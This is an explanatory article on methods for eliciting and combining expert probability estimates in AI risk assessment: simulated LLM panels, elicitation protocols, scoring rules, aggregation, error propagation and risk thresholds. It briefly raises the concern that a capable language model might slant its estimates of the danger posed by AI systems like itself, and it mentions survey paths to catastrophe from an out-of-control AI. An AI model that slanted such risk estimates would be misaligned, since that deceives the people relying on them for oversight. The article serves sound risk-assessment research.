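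Simulated panels also understate their uncertainty. Personas run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and by only 0.5 points after they read a summary of each other's views. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between underlying models.

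Nobody has shown that simulated experts give accurate probabilities of rare harms. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since language models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and a sufficiently capable one might slant its answers. For now, simulated panels seem most useful for tasks whose results a person can check. They can reveal an ambiguous question before experts see it, or show which estimates depend on new evidence. For example, when Lorenz and Fritz reran the ice-sheet study with later observations, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

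### Wording the question and choosing the scale

A question needs a stated outcome, period and set of conditions, all of which "How likely is an AI-enabled pandemic?" lacks. The biosecurity survey specified more than 100,000 deaths, the year 2028 and, as the condition, a particular test result. In the pilot workshop, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI system, given the hardest task the system could solve. They were told to assume that the group had full access to the system and had completed the earlier steps of the attack, and that its chance of success without AI was 25%. Murray and colleagues dropped the answers of two experts who still misread the question.

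Lorenz and Fritz found a similar misunderstanding in their simulated panels. A briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was meant to ask about the loss among those who pay, but most of the personas started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, which is the average loss over all victims. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

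Conditional questions need careful wording when the answers will guide a decision. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments impose mandates when a disease is spreading fast. The same confusion can affect questions about AI safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, half of new models each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the other half each have a 0.1% chance. Safeguards halve the risk, and developers add them to 90% of the more dangerous models and 10% of the others. The chance of disaster is then about 0.9% for a model with safeguards and 0.3% for a model without them. An expert who correctly reports both numbers will seem to be saying that safeguards triple the risk. Karger and colleagues recommend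 asking what would happen if someone introduced the measure immediately and everything else stayed the same.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two common formats for forecasting an uncertain quantity, such as the damage from an attack. Forecasters can assign probabilities to a set of ranges, or they can name values, such as the amount that the damage has a 95% chance of staying below. The first format is prone to partition dependence, because somebody has to choose the ranges. The second depends on experts giving wide enough limits, which they often fail to do.

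SaferAI asks for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the limits. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The "best guess" is ambiguous, because experts tend to report the single most likely value, which can differ a lot from the average. For example, suppose an expert's uncertainty about an attack's success rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 2 and 100. The most likely rate is 1%, but the average is about 2%, and calculating expected harm requires the average. SaferAI therefore fits a curve to all four answers.

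The response format can greatly affect answers about very small probabilities, so a designer could ask each question both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and report the difference between the answers. Reference events should have causes the experts understand, and the list should include events much less likely than any plausible answer. The form should also allow "less than 1 in X", which the analyst can record as an upper limit instead of a point estimate.

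### Narrow questions or one overall question

SaferAI breaks each attack into steps and asks about each step separately. Others ask directly for the overall probability. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for example, experts estimated how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available.

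A discussion below SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* sets out the case for each approach. A commenter, Fabien, guessed that experts would do better if they saw everything known about a new AI system and estimated the annual damage directly. He thought SaferAI's calculation left out considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if companies lose enough money, they will improve their defences. An expert can allow for both effects when estimating the total damage, but not when estimating the chance of getting past a login page.

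Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. He cited a textbook that points to three older studies in which breaking up a question improved the answers. Experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and he worried that people estimating a total may each picture a different scenario without anyone noticing. Breaking up a question also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in choosing safeguards.

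Kryś had said that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the apparent consensus hides this. Kryś answered that some of the disagreement about totals may come from different readings of the question. He conceded that SaferAI had not tested whether narrow questions still help once the answers are combined. The model treats its inputs as independent, and modelling their connections would require more estimates, which experts might get wrong.

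Fabien's point about consensus seems right, and it applies to any scheme that builds its own model around experts' answers. The number of possible connections also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Many participants in their workshop doubted that very detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data.

But people who estimate the probability of a whole chain of events directly tend to overrate it, because of the conjunction error. It is therefore sensible to ask both ways and investigate the difference. Suppose the steps multiply to 0.5% and the experts' median for the whole attack is 3%. The experts may know of a route that the model omits, they may think that success at one step makes the next easier, or they may have failed to multiply the probabilities. If they lower their estimate to 0.6% after seeing the breakdown, they probably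 failed to multiply. If they stay at 3% and can explain why, the model needs revising. Kryś said SaferAI would like to use both approaches, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

### Running the panel

The main protocols differ in how much the experts influence each other and whether they must agree at the end.

| Protocol | How experts interact | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They read an anonymous summary of the others' estimates and reasons, then revise | Usually the median or mean of the last round |
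| IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") | They answer alone, discuss the differences, then answer alone again | An average; they need not agree |
| Sheffield framework | They answer alone, then a facilitator leads them to a joint judgment | One agreed distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Usually they answer alone, and also answer test questions | An average weighted by performance on the test questions |

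Anonymity in a Delphi study keeps junior members from deferring to famous ones, but the rounds are slow. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate of three to four months for a three-round study. A US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, took hundreds of experts and several years.

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, a modified form of Delphi. In the pilot workshop, experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers split them into two groups, because members of groups larger than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. This seems a better use of the experts' time than seeking agreement, because people can agree on a wrong answer just as easily as on a right one. Murray and colleagues cite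 research in which such discussion made answers more accurate.

The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, seeks a single answer. The experts discuss the question, then describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all of them. This forces them to take opposing arguments seriously and gives the risk model one input. But a reader can no longer see who disagreed. If three experts started at 1%, 5% and 30%, a decision-maker probably wants to know that.

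### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Experts' self-reported certainty is an unreliable guide to how much weight their estimates should get. In the ransomware study, the researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where her best guess was far from the group's average, as she should if she respects the others' judgment. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38.

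Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead weights experts by their performance. Experts answer a set of test questions from their field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values mark off four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from those shares at least as much as the tested expert did.

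| | Truth below her range | In the lower half | In the upper half | Above her range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Ella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if Ella's information score is twice Dana's, Dana gets more than 2,000 times as much weight. Many studies also set the weight to zero below a cut-off. In practice the method often picks one or two experts and ignores the rest, based on about two dozen questions.

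Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions in each study and scored the combined judgment on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, because equal weights gave better calibration on the held-out questions. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had criticised earlier validations for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he held questions out, he found that performance weights had no reliable advantage over a simple average.

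Calibration matters more than narrow ranges when a scheme needs an upper limit on a risk, so these results provide little reason to abandon equal weights. Unequal weights may also make little difference to the result. In the ice-sheet study, which used Cooke's method, the weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted one.

The larger difficulty for AI risk is finding suitable test questions. Ice experts can be tested on past melting, but for AI-enabled bioterrorism there are only questions about related subjects, such as laboratory accidents or benchmark results. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so weighting panelists by their scores on such questions would probably have barely changed the panel's extinction estimates, while making them look better supported. Test questions are still useful for finding people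 who misunderstand the response format or give absurdly narrow ranges.

### Scoring answers when the truth stays unknown

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare each forecast with. *Reciprocal scoring* uses other people's forecasts instead. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and reach a good answer, her best strategy is to work hard and look for the same answer.

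Karger and colleagues tested whether this motivates people as well as ordinary scoring does in an experiment with 1,284 members of the public in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups with different rules for winning a $100 prize. In the table, errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

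| Group | How to win the prize | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | Come closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | Come closest to the true outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on this measure and slightly worse on a second one that counted participants' whole ranges. Both methods clearly beat the random draw. The researchers then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 pandemic policies would affect deaths, a question whose answer nobody will ever observe.

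The experiment shows that people try to match a panel they think is good. The superforecasters were good at these questions, with a median error of −0.87, so matching them was nearly the same task as finding the truth. No one knows whether the panel is good at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

A simplified version of Karger and colleagues' model shows how a biased panel can distort a forecaster's report. The forecaster wants both to be right and to win the prize, so she loses points in proportion to the squared distance between her report and the truth, and in proportion to the squared distance between her report and the panel's. Her best report is then a weighted average of her own credence and what she expects the panel to say. Suppose she believes that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction, expects the panel to say 0.4%, and gives matching the panel four times as much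 weight as being right. She will report (3% + 4 × 0.4%) / 5, or about 0.9%. If everyone on the panel reasons this way, they can all privately believe 3% and report much less, because each expects the others to.

Karger and colleagues reply that expecting bias from forecasters with strong records isn't worthwhile. But those records come from other kinds of questions, and the tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has evidence that the other team may lack. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so she should use it. This reasoning works for a fact that someone might look up, but not for an argument that the other team has heard and rejected. Much of the disagreement about AI is over such arguments.

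Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. If everyone expects the others to say zero, saying zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues suggest including people known to work hard, keeping team membership anonymous and having judges rate the written reasons. These precautions address laziness and collusion but not sincere mistakes that the teams share.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. For example, the question might be whether a certain risk is above 1%. If 30% of the panel say yes and the typical prediction was 20%, each person who said yes earns the logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41. The other 70% said no, and the typical prediction for that answer was 80%, so each of them gets the logarithm of 70/80, about −0.13. Everyone also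 earns points for predicting the split accurately.

The rule encourages honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more panelists to agree with her than the others expect, so her true answer is the one she expects to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes a large panel whose members share the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful for nine cybersecurity experts. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys.

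Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong. If they all learned the subject from the same misleading papers, they will give the same wrong answer and predict that the others will too. Prelec and colleagues later proposed choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted, which can overturn a mistaken majority. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so "no" is more common than predicted. The method needs a minority who know the right answer. If nobody does, comparing the panel's answers with each other will not reveal the mistake.

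### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. A third option, the *geometric mean of odds*, averages the experts' log odds and converts the result back to a probability. Their log odds are −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, which average −2.80, or a probability of about 5.8%. If the developer must stop when the combined estimate is above 10%, it has to stop under the mean but not under the other two rules.

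| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer and barely changes whether the lowest is 1% or 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. This sensitivity is a serious weakness if people write 0.01% merely to mean "very unlikely". The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the influence of careless and manipulative experts, but also that of a lone expert who has found a real danger.

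The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they understand the world in different ways and each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the probability of an incident is the mean, 12%. If they all saw the same evidence and their answers differ because of random errors on the log-odds scale, averaging the log odds removes more of the error. Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like the first case, since it persists after weeks of discussion. A decision based on expected harm should therefore lean toward the mean, unless there is reason to think the expert who gave the high answer was careless.

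Averaging people's forecasts usually improves on individual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a simple forecast of no change, but they did not beat a forecast that extended the current trend. Comparing the panel's answer with such simple forecasts is therefore worthwhile where data exist.

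In a model with several steps, the result also depends on whether averaging across experts comes before or after multiplying across steps. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two steps and another gives 50% to each. Averaging first gives 30% for each step and 9% for both together. Multiplying first gives 1% and 25%, which average to 13%. The second method keeps each expert's estimates together. SaferAI's simulation does this by drawing all the inputs for each run from one randomly chosen expert.

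*Extremising* pushes the combined probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number above 1. This is done because each expert may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 80%. Someone who had all three pieces would be at 98.5%, since evidence adds up in log odds. If all three people had seen the same evidence, the right answer would still be 80%. The correct amount of extremising depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which is rarely known.

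Extremizing usually means moving the combined estimate away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for rare events. Suppose three experts start from a 1% base rate, and separate warning signs move each of them to 5%. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 lowers the combined estimate to 1.2%, but someone who saw all three signs would estimate 59%. Moving away from 50% makes sense only if the experts started there. An analyst who wants to combine separate evidence should ask each expert for her starting probability as well as her final one.

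### Correcting the result

If a panel has answered many questions with known outcomes, an analyst can estimate its typical error and correct for it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a common method based on the straight-line model from the previous section:

L(corrected) = a + b × L(stated),

where L is the log odds. The analyst chooses the values of a and b that would have made past answers most accurate. The paper cites several studies in which such corrections improved forecasts.

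The correction assumes that the panel makes the same error on the new questions, and this assumption can fail badly for small probabilities. Suppose a panel was overconfident on general-knowledge questions, and the best correction there was to halve the log odds. The same correction turns a risk that the panel puts at 0.1% into 3.1%. But if the panel overstates rare risks with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the right correction is to divide the log odds by 0.6, which gives 0.001%. The two results differ by a factor of about 3,000, and the analyst cannot tell from data on general-knowledge questions which correction to use.

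Whether a correction helps also depends on the subject of the forecast. Raising all the tournament's forecasts of technological progress would have improved those about AI tests and worsened those about carbon removal. A narrower correction for AI abilities has somewhat better support, because the biosecurity panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Even that correction would give little information about the chance of an epidemic once AI has the ability.

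A correction can also become wrong when the procedure changes. If individual experts are overconfident, averaging their answers already moves the result toward the middle, so a correction learned on individuals can make the average too cautious. Feedback, discussion or a new response format can change the errors too. Some experts will double their log odds if they know that an analyst will halve them.

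## Tracing an input error through the calculation

Experts' probabilities will contain some error even after careful elicitation, and its effect depends on the calculation that uses them. The same error can make one result seven times too high and barely affect another, so a scheme's designers should work out the effect before deciding how accurate the inputs need to be.

### Chains, alternatives and updates

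In a chain, every step has to succeed for the harm to occur, so the risk is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true 20% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then has a 0.032% chance of success. If experts estimate 30% for every step, each estimate is 1.5 times too high, and the model gives 0.243%, which is 7.6 times too high.

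Independent errors distort the product less, because some overstatements cancel some understatements. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the typical error in a sum of n independent terms grows with √n instead of n. If each of the five estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5. Most panels probably fall between fully shared and independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the factor is 4.8. With ten steps instead of five, the product is typically off by a factor of 58 if the errors are fully shared, but only 3.6 if they are independent.

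A model with more steps can still be more accurate, because people may make smaller errors on each step than on the whole. Under the straight-line model of distortion from earlier, with a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50%, someone who estimates a true risk of 0.001% directly will say 0.1%, which is 100 times too high. If the same risk consists of five steps with a 10% chance each, she will say 21% for each step. The product is then 0.042%, which is 42 times too high.

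When several unlikely routes lead to the same harm, their probabilities approximately add, so five routes with a 0.2% chance each give a total of about 1%. If the experts overstate every route's probability by a factor of 1.5, the total is also too high by a factor of 1.5, at about 1.5%. If the errors are the same size but independent, they partly average out, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 1.2. They average out less if one route makes up most of the risk, because the total is then about as wrong as the estimate for that route. Leaving out a route always makes the total too low.

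In a Bayesian update, an assessor revises a starting probability as evidence arrives. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each turn even odds into 243 to 1, raising the assessor's probability from 50% to 99.6%. If they are really one piece that she counted five times, the right probability is 75%. The chance that the claim is false is then 25%, about 60 times her estimate of 0.4%. Several tests of an AI system's alignment can overlap in this way if they share a flaw.

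Overstated likelihood ratios compound with each piece of evidence. If the true ratio in the example is 2 instead of 3, the five independent pieces justify only 97%. An error in the starting probability changes the final odds by the same factor as the starting odds. With the same five pieces at a ratio of 3 each, the assessor ends at 71% if she starts at 1%, but at 20% if she starts at 0.1%.

| Calculation with five inputs | All too high by a factor of 1.5 | Independent errors, typically a factor of 1.5 |
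|---|---|---|
| Chain | Result 7.6 times too high | Typically off by a factor of 2.5 |
| Equal, unlikely alternatives | Result 1.5 times too high | Typically off by a factor of 1.2 |
| Likelihood ratios in an update | Final odds 7.6 times too high | Final odds typically off by a factor of 2.5 |

### Finding the input that matters most

Real models mix these structures. For example, suppose a group has a 20% chance of attempting a biological attack in a given year. If it tries, it has a 5% chance of synthesizing a virus and a 1% chance of stealing one. If it obtains one, it has a 50% chance of releasing it. The annual risk is 20% × (5% + 1%) × 50%, or 0.6%.

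The simplest measure of an input's importance is its *partial derivative*, the rate at which the result changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. Another is the *one-at-a-time swing*, the distance the result moves when an analyst varies only that input across its plausible range.

| Input | Best guess | Percentage points of risk per point of input | 90% range for the input | Risk across that range |
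|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group tries | 20% | 0.03 | 10% to 40% | 0.30% to 1.2% |
| Synthesis succeeds | 5% | 0.10 | 1% to 25% | 0.20% to 2.6% |
| Theft succeeds | 1% | 0.10 | 0.25% to 4% | 0.53% to 0.90% |
| Release succeeds | 50% | 0.012 | 33% to 75% | 0.40% to 0.90% |

Synthesis and theft have the same derivative, but the experts are much less sure about synthesis in absolute terms, so synthesis has a far larger swing. An organiser who can convene one more panel should ask it about synthesis.

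*Monte Carlo simulation* shows what happens when several inputs are wrong at once, which swings don't. It draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. If the draws are independent and each range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results in this example fall between 0.15% and 3.3%. The average result is about 1.1%, nearly twice the 0.6% calculated from the best guesses, because high draws raise the risk by more than low draws reduce it. Combining only best guesses can therefore understate the expected risk, even if each one is a sensible middle value.

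### What a simulation misses

The simulated range is too narrow if the input errors tend to go in the same direction. If the experts' general pessimism or optimism affects all four answers, so that the inputs rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to between 0.04% and 8.7%. Drawing all the inputs for a run from one expert, as SaferAI does, preserves the differences between optimistic and pessimistic experts, but it can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

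The formula can also be wrong when every input is right. Suppose an attack has three hurdles. One group in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance of passing each hurdle, while the other groups have a 1% chance. Overall, about 10% of groups would pass each hurdle, and multiplying these figures gives a 0.1% chance of passing all three. The true figure is 7.3%. Almost every group that passes the first hurdle is skilled, so its chance of passing the second is 82%, not 10%. Drawing more random values for the three inputs will not reveal the mistake. The experts need to estimate the chance of each step for groups that have already completed the earlier ones.

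Other structural mistakes are harder to fix by rewording a question. If the model of the biological attack leaves out a third way of obtaining the virus, and that way is as likely to work as the other two combined, the true risk is twice the calculated one. The simulation's output range will still look precise, so it is worth comparing the results of several models with different structures, as well as varying the numbers within one.

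### Why diagnoses tolerate noisy probabilities

Some experiments with *Bayesian networks* suggest that rough inputs are good enough. These networks are diagrams of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues) tests how precise the probabilities have to be for medical diagnosis. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) summarises the results and tries to explain them.

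The researchers took three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables, and treated the original probabilities as correct. They then added random noise to the log odds. Even the mildest noise typically changed the odds by a factor of ten, enough to turn a probability of 80% into 29% or 98%. They tested the noisy networks on simulated patients and recorded the average probability that each network gave to the true diagnosis. This average was 97.8% without noise and with all the test results available, and adding noise lowered performance only modestly.

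Henrion and colleagues give two reasons why input errors had little measured effect. With many test results, the correct probability of a disease is usually close to 0 or 1, where even a large error in the odds changes the probability by only a few percentage points. If the odds fall by a factor of ten, 99.9% becomes 99.0%. Their measure, the average probability given to the true outcome, is also unaffected by noise that leaves the average forecast unchanged. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One system gives every patient 70%, while another gives a random half of them 100% and the other half 40%. Both give the true outcome an average probability of 58%, but the first has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.30. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a proper scoring rule.

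The noise also drew criticism because, at the levels used, most noisy probabilities end up near 0 or 1 instead of near their original values. *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) argues that differences in sensitivity may be valid only at lower noise levels, where the noisy values still form a single peak.

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the test on a network for liver diseases, using records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis again seemed insensitive to noise. They then counted how often the network chose the right disease, and ran the same test on models of other medical datasets. Small amounts of noise had minimal effect, but accuracy fell at lower noise levels than the earlier experiments had suggested. Overconfident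 probabilities did less harm than symmetric noise, and much less than underconfident ones. One likely reason is that making probabilities more extreme often leaves the same disease ranked first.

### When a small change matters

*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) shows that small errors can have large effects. Its example is a network about a building's fire alarm. When there is a report of people leaving the building but no sign of smoke, the network gives a 50% chance that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the initial probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises this result to 65%. Lowering the chance of a false report from 1% to 0.47% has the same effect. But no change to the probabilities for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving could raise the result to 65%.

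They prove a limit on such effects. If p is an input for a variable with two possible values, and q is the resulting probability, then the partial derivative of q with respect to p can never exceed

q(1 − q) / p(1 − p)

in size. The limit is high when the input is close to 0 or 1 and the result is not. For larger changes, the rule is simpler: changing one input can never move the log odds of the result by more than it moves the log odds of the input. Raising an input from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles its odds, so it can move a result from 50% to at most about 67%. Raising an input from 50% to 50.1%, also a change of 0.1 percentage points, can move the same result by only about 0.1 points.

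An analyst can apply this limit without knowing the rest of the network. A 90% result will stay at 85% or above as long as the odds of one input change by a factor of less than 1.59. A 60% result will stay at 55% or above only if the factor is less than 1.23. This helps explain why the diagnoses were robust, since the same input error can move a confident result by fewer percentage points. If several inputs change, the factors multiply, so five inputs whose odds are each off by a factor of 1.5 can change the odds of the result by a factor of up to 7.6.

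Neither the experiments nor the limit should reassure someone estimating a rare harm. A change from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate would count as robust under a test that allows a change of five points. But the expected harm has tripled, and the risk may have crossed a threshold. In a chain of small probabilities, relative errors carry through to the product almost in full. If five small inputs each received independent noise at the mildest level in the 1996 experiments, their product would typically be off by a factor of about 170.

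In a diagnosis, evidence about the patient can outweigh a bad starting probability, but a forecast of an unprecedented attack has few observations to correct it. Henrion and colleagues warn that predictions may be more sensitive to noise than diagnoses, and they did not test the systematic biases that psychologists find in human judgments. Their finding that overconfidence is relatively safe is also unlikely to carry over to such forecasts, because overconfidence may leave the ranking of diseases unchanged but can turn a 1% risk into 0.1%.

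### Which average to use when estimates are far apart

A simulation with wide input ranges produces many low risks and a few high ones, so its results have no obvious central value. This led to a dispute in 2022 over a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Each respondent estimated the probability of every step in a six-step path to a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. The survey's organiser picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

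The geometric mean of odds across the results was about 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean was about 9.65%. More than half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at or above 50%. The organiser concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and that people had overlooked this because they expected high and low answers to cancel out. They don't cancel out when the steps' probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a further step at 100% can't raise the total.

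Critics replied that the arithmetic mean is the right probability for betting. Suppose you think the chance of an event is either 1% or 49%, with each equally likely. Across 1,000 such cases, you should expect about 250 events, so your probability is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A $20 ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $25 to you on average, but you would refuse it if you used the 9% figure. The same reasoning applies to paying for protection against a catastrophe.

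The critics are right about the betting probability if the simulated results describe the decision-maker's uncertainty. But a few high results can make up much of the arithmetic mean. The 5% of results at or above 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the 9.65%, so the answers that produced them are worth checking.

The organiser replied that the spread of results mattered more than either average. The spread does matter if further research could show whether the risk is high or low before the decision. Suppose a costly safeguard is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. If the average estimate is 9.65%, a developer that must decide now should add the safeguard, but one that can wait might first investigate the most uncertain step. If no further information will arrive, only the average affects the decision, provided the safeguard prevents the same share of the risk whether the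 risk is high or low.

The simulation combined different people's answers, which is a larger problem than the choice of average. If one person gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. Randomly picking one of their two answers at each step gives an average total of only 2.6%. This method treats a general disagreement about AI as six unrelated disagreements, so high totals are much rarer in the simulation than among the people surveyed.

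In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the difference. Mixing answers from different people makes sense if people's errors on different steps are unrelated. But someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, for the same reasons. Keeping each person's answers together seems the better default because it preserves this connection.

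### People misjudge products

People who receive the probabilities for a chain may also misuse them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 members of the public to divide a hypothetical $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes, with the goal of maximizing the chance of surviving all three. Participants saw each catastrophe's current probability and how much the money would reduce it.

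Humanity has to survive every catastrophe, so the goal is to maximise the product of the survival probabilities. A small increase in a low probability can therefore improve overall survival more than a large increase in a higher one. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%, although that increase is eight times as large in percentage points. The best allocation depends on how much spending raises each survival probability relative to the probability itself.

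Participants correctly gave more money to projects that reduced a risk more per dollar, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the catastrophes that humanity was least likely to survive. It did not help to describe the projects in terms of survival or to show the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival probability. In the version that showed this factor, 59% of participants failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions, and those who passed still made similar mistakes.

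The participants were lay people, and Elga and colleagues note that the study needs repeating with policymakers. The mistake also does little harm when every catastrophe is unlikely. If the chances of survival are 99% and 98%, raising either by half a percentage point increases their product by almost the same amount.

The mistake could matter more when people choose safeguards against an attack with several steps. Suppose the attacker has an 80% chance of completing one step and a 10% chance of completing the next, for an 8% chance of completing both. One safeguard lowers the 80% to 50%, and another lowers the 10% to 4%. The first looks better but leaves a total risk of 5%, while the second leaves 3.2%. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so they don't have to multiply the probabilities themselves.

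## Comparing an estimated risk with a threshold

A risk estimate affects a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. If the estimated chance of a harm is above the limit, the developer adds safeguards or stops. But an estimate can fall below the limit just because it is wrong, and companies often describe risks in words such as "very low", which nobody can compare with a numerical limit.

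### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A usable risk threshold specifies a harm, a unit of exposure and a probability. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours has all three. Murray and colleagues convert it to one failure in about 114,000 aircraft-years. An AI company could adopt a similar limit, such as a 1% annual chance of a biological attack by any one group that uses its model.

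Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern the harm itself. However, they also consider risk thresholds harder to apply reliably. They recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, use it to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions.

The biological attack in the previous section had an annual risk of 0.6%. If the limit is 1%, the risk reaches that limit when the chance of synthesizing the virus rises from 5% to 9%. Experts can estimate the laboratory test score at which an AI system would help attackers that much, and the company can adopt that score as its capability threshold. The experts then give their estimates before anyone knows which release will depend on them, and outsiders can repeat the test. But the experts' errors still matter. If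 systems with that score actually raise the chance of synthesis to 20%, the company will accept a risk of 2.1% while believing it has kept to 1%.

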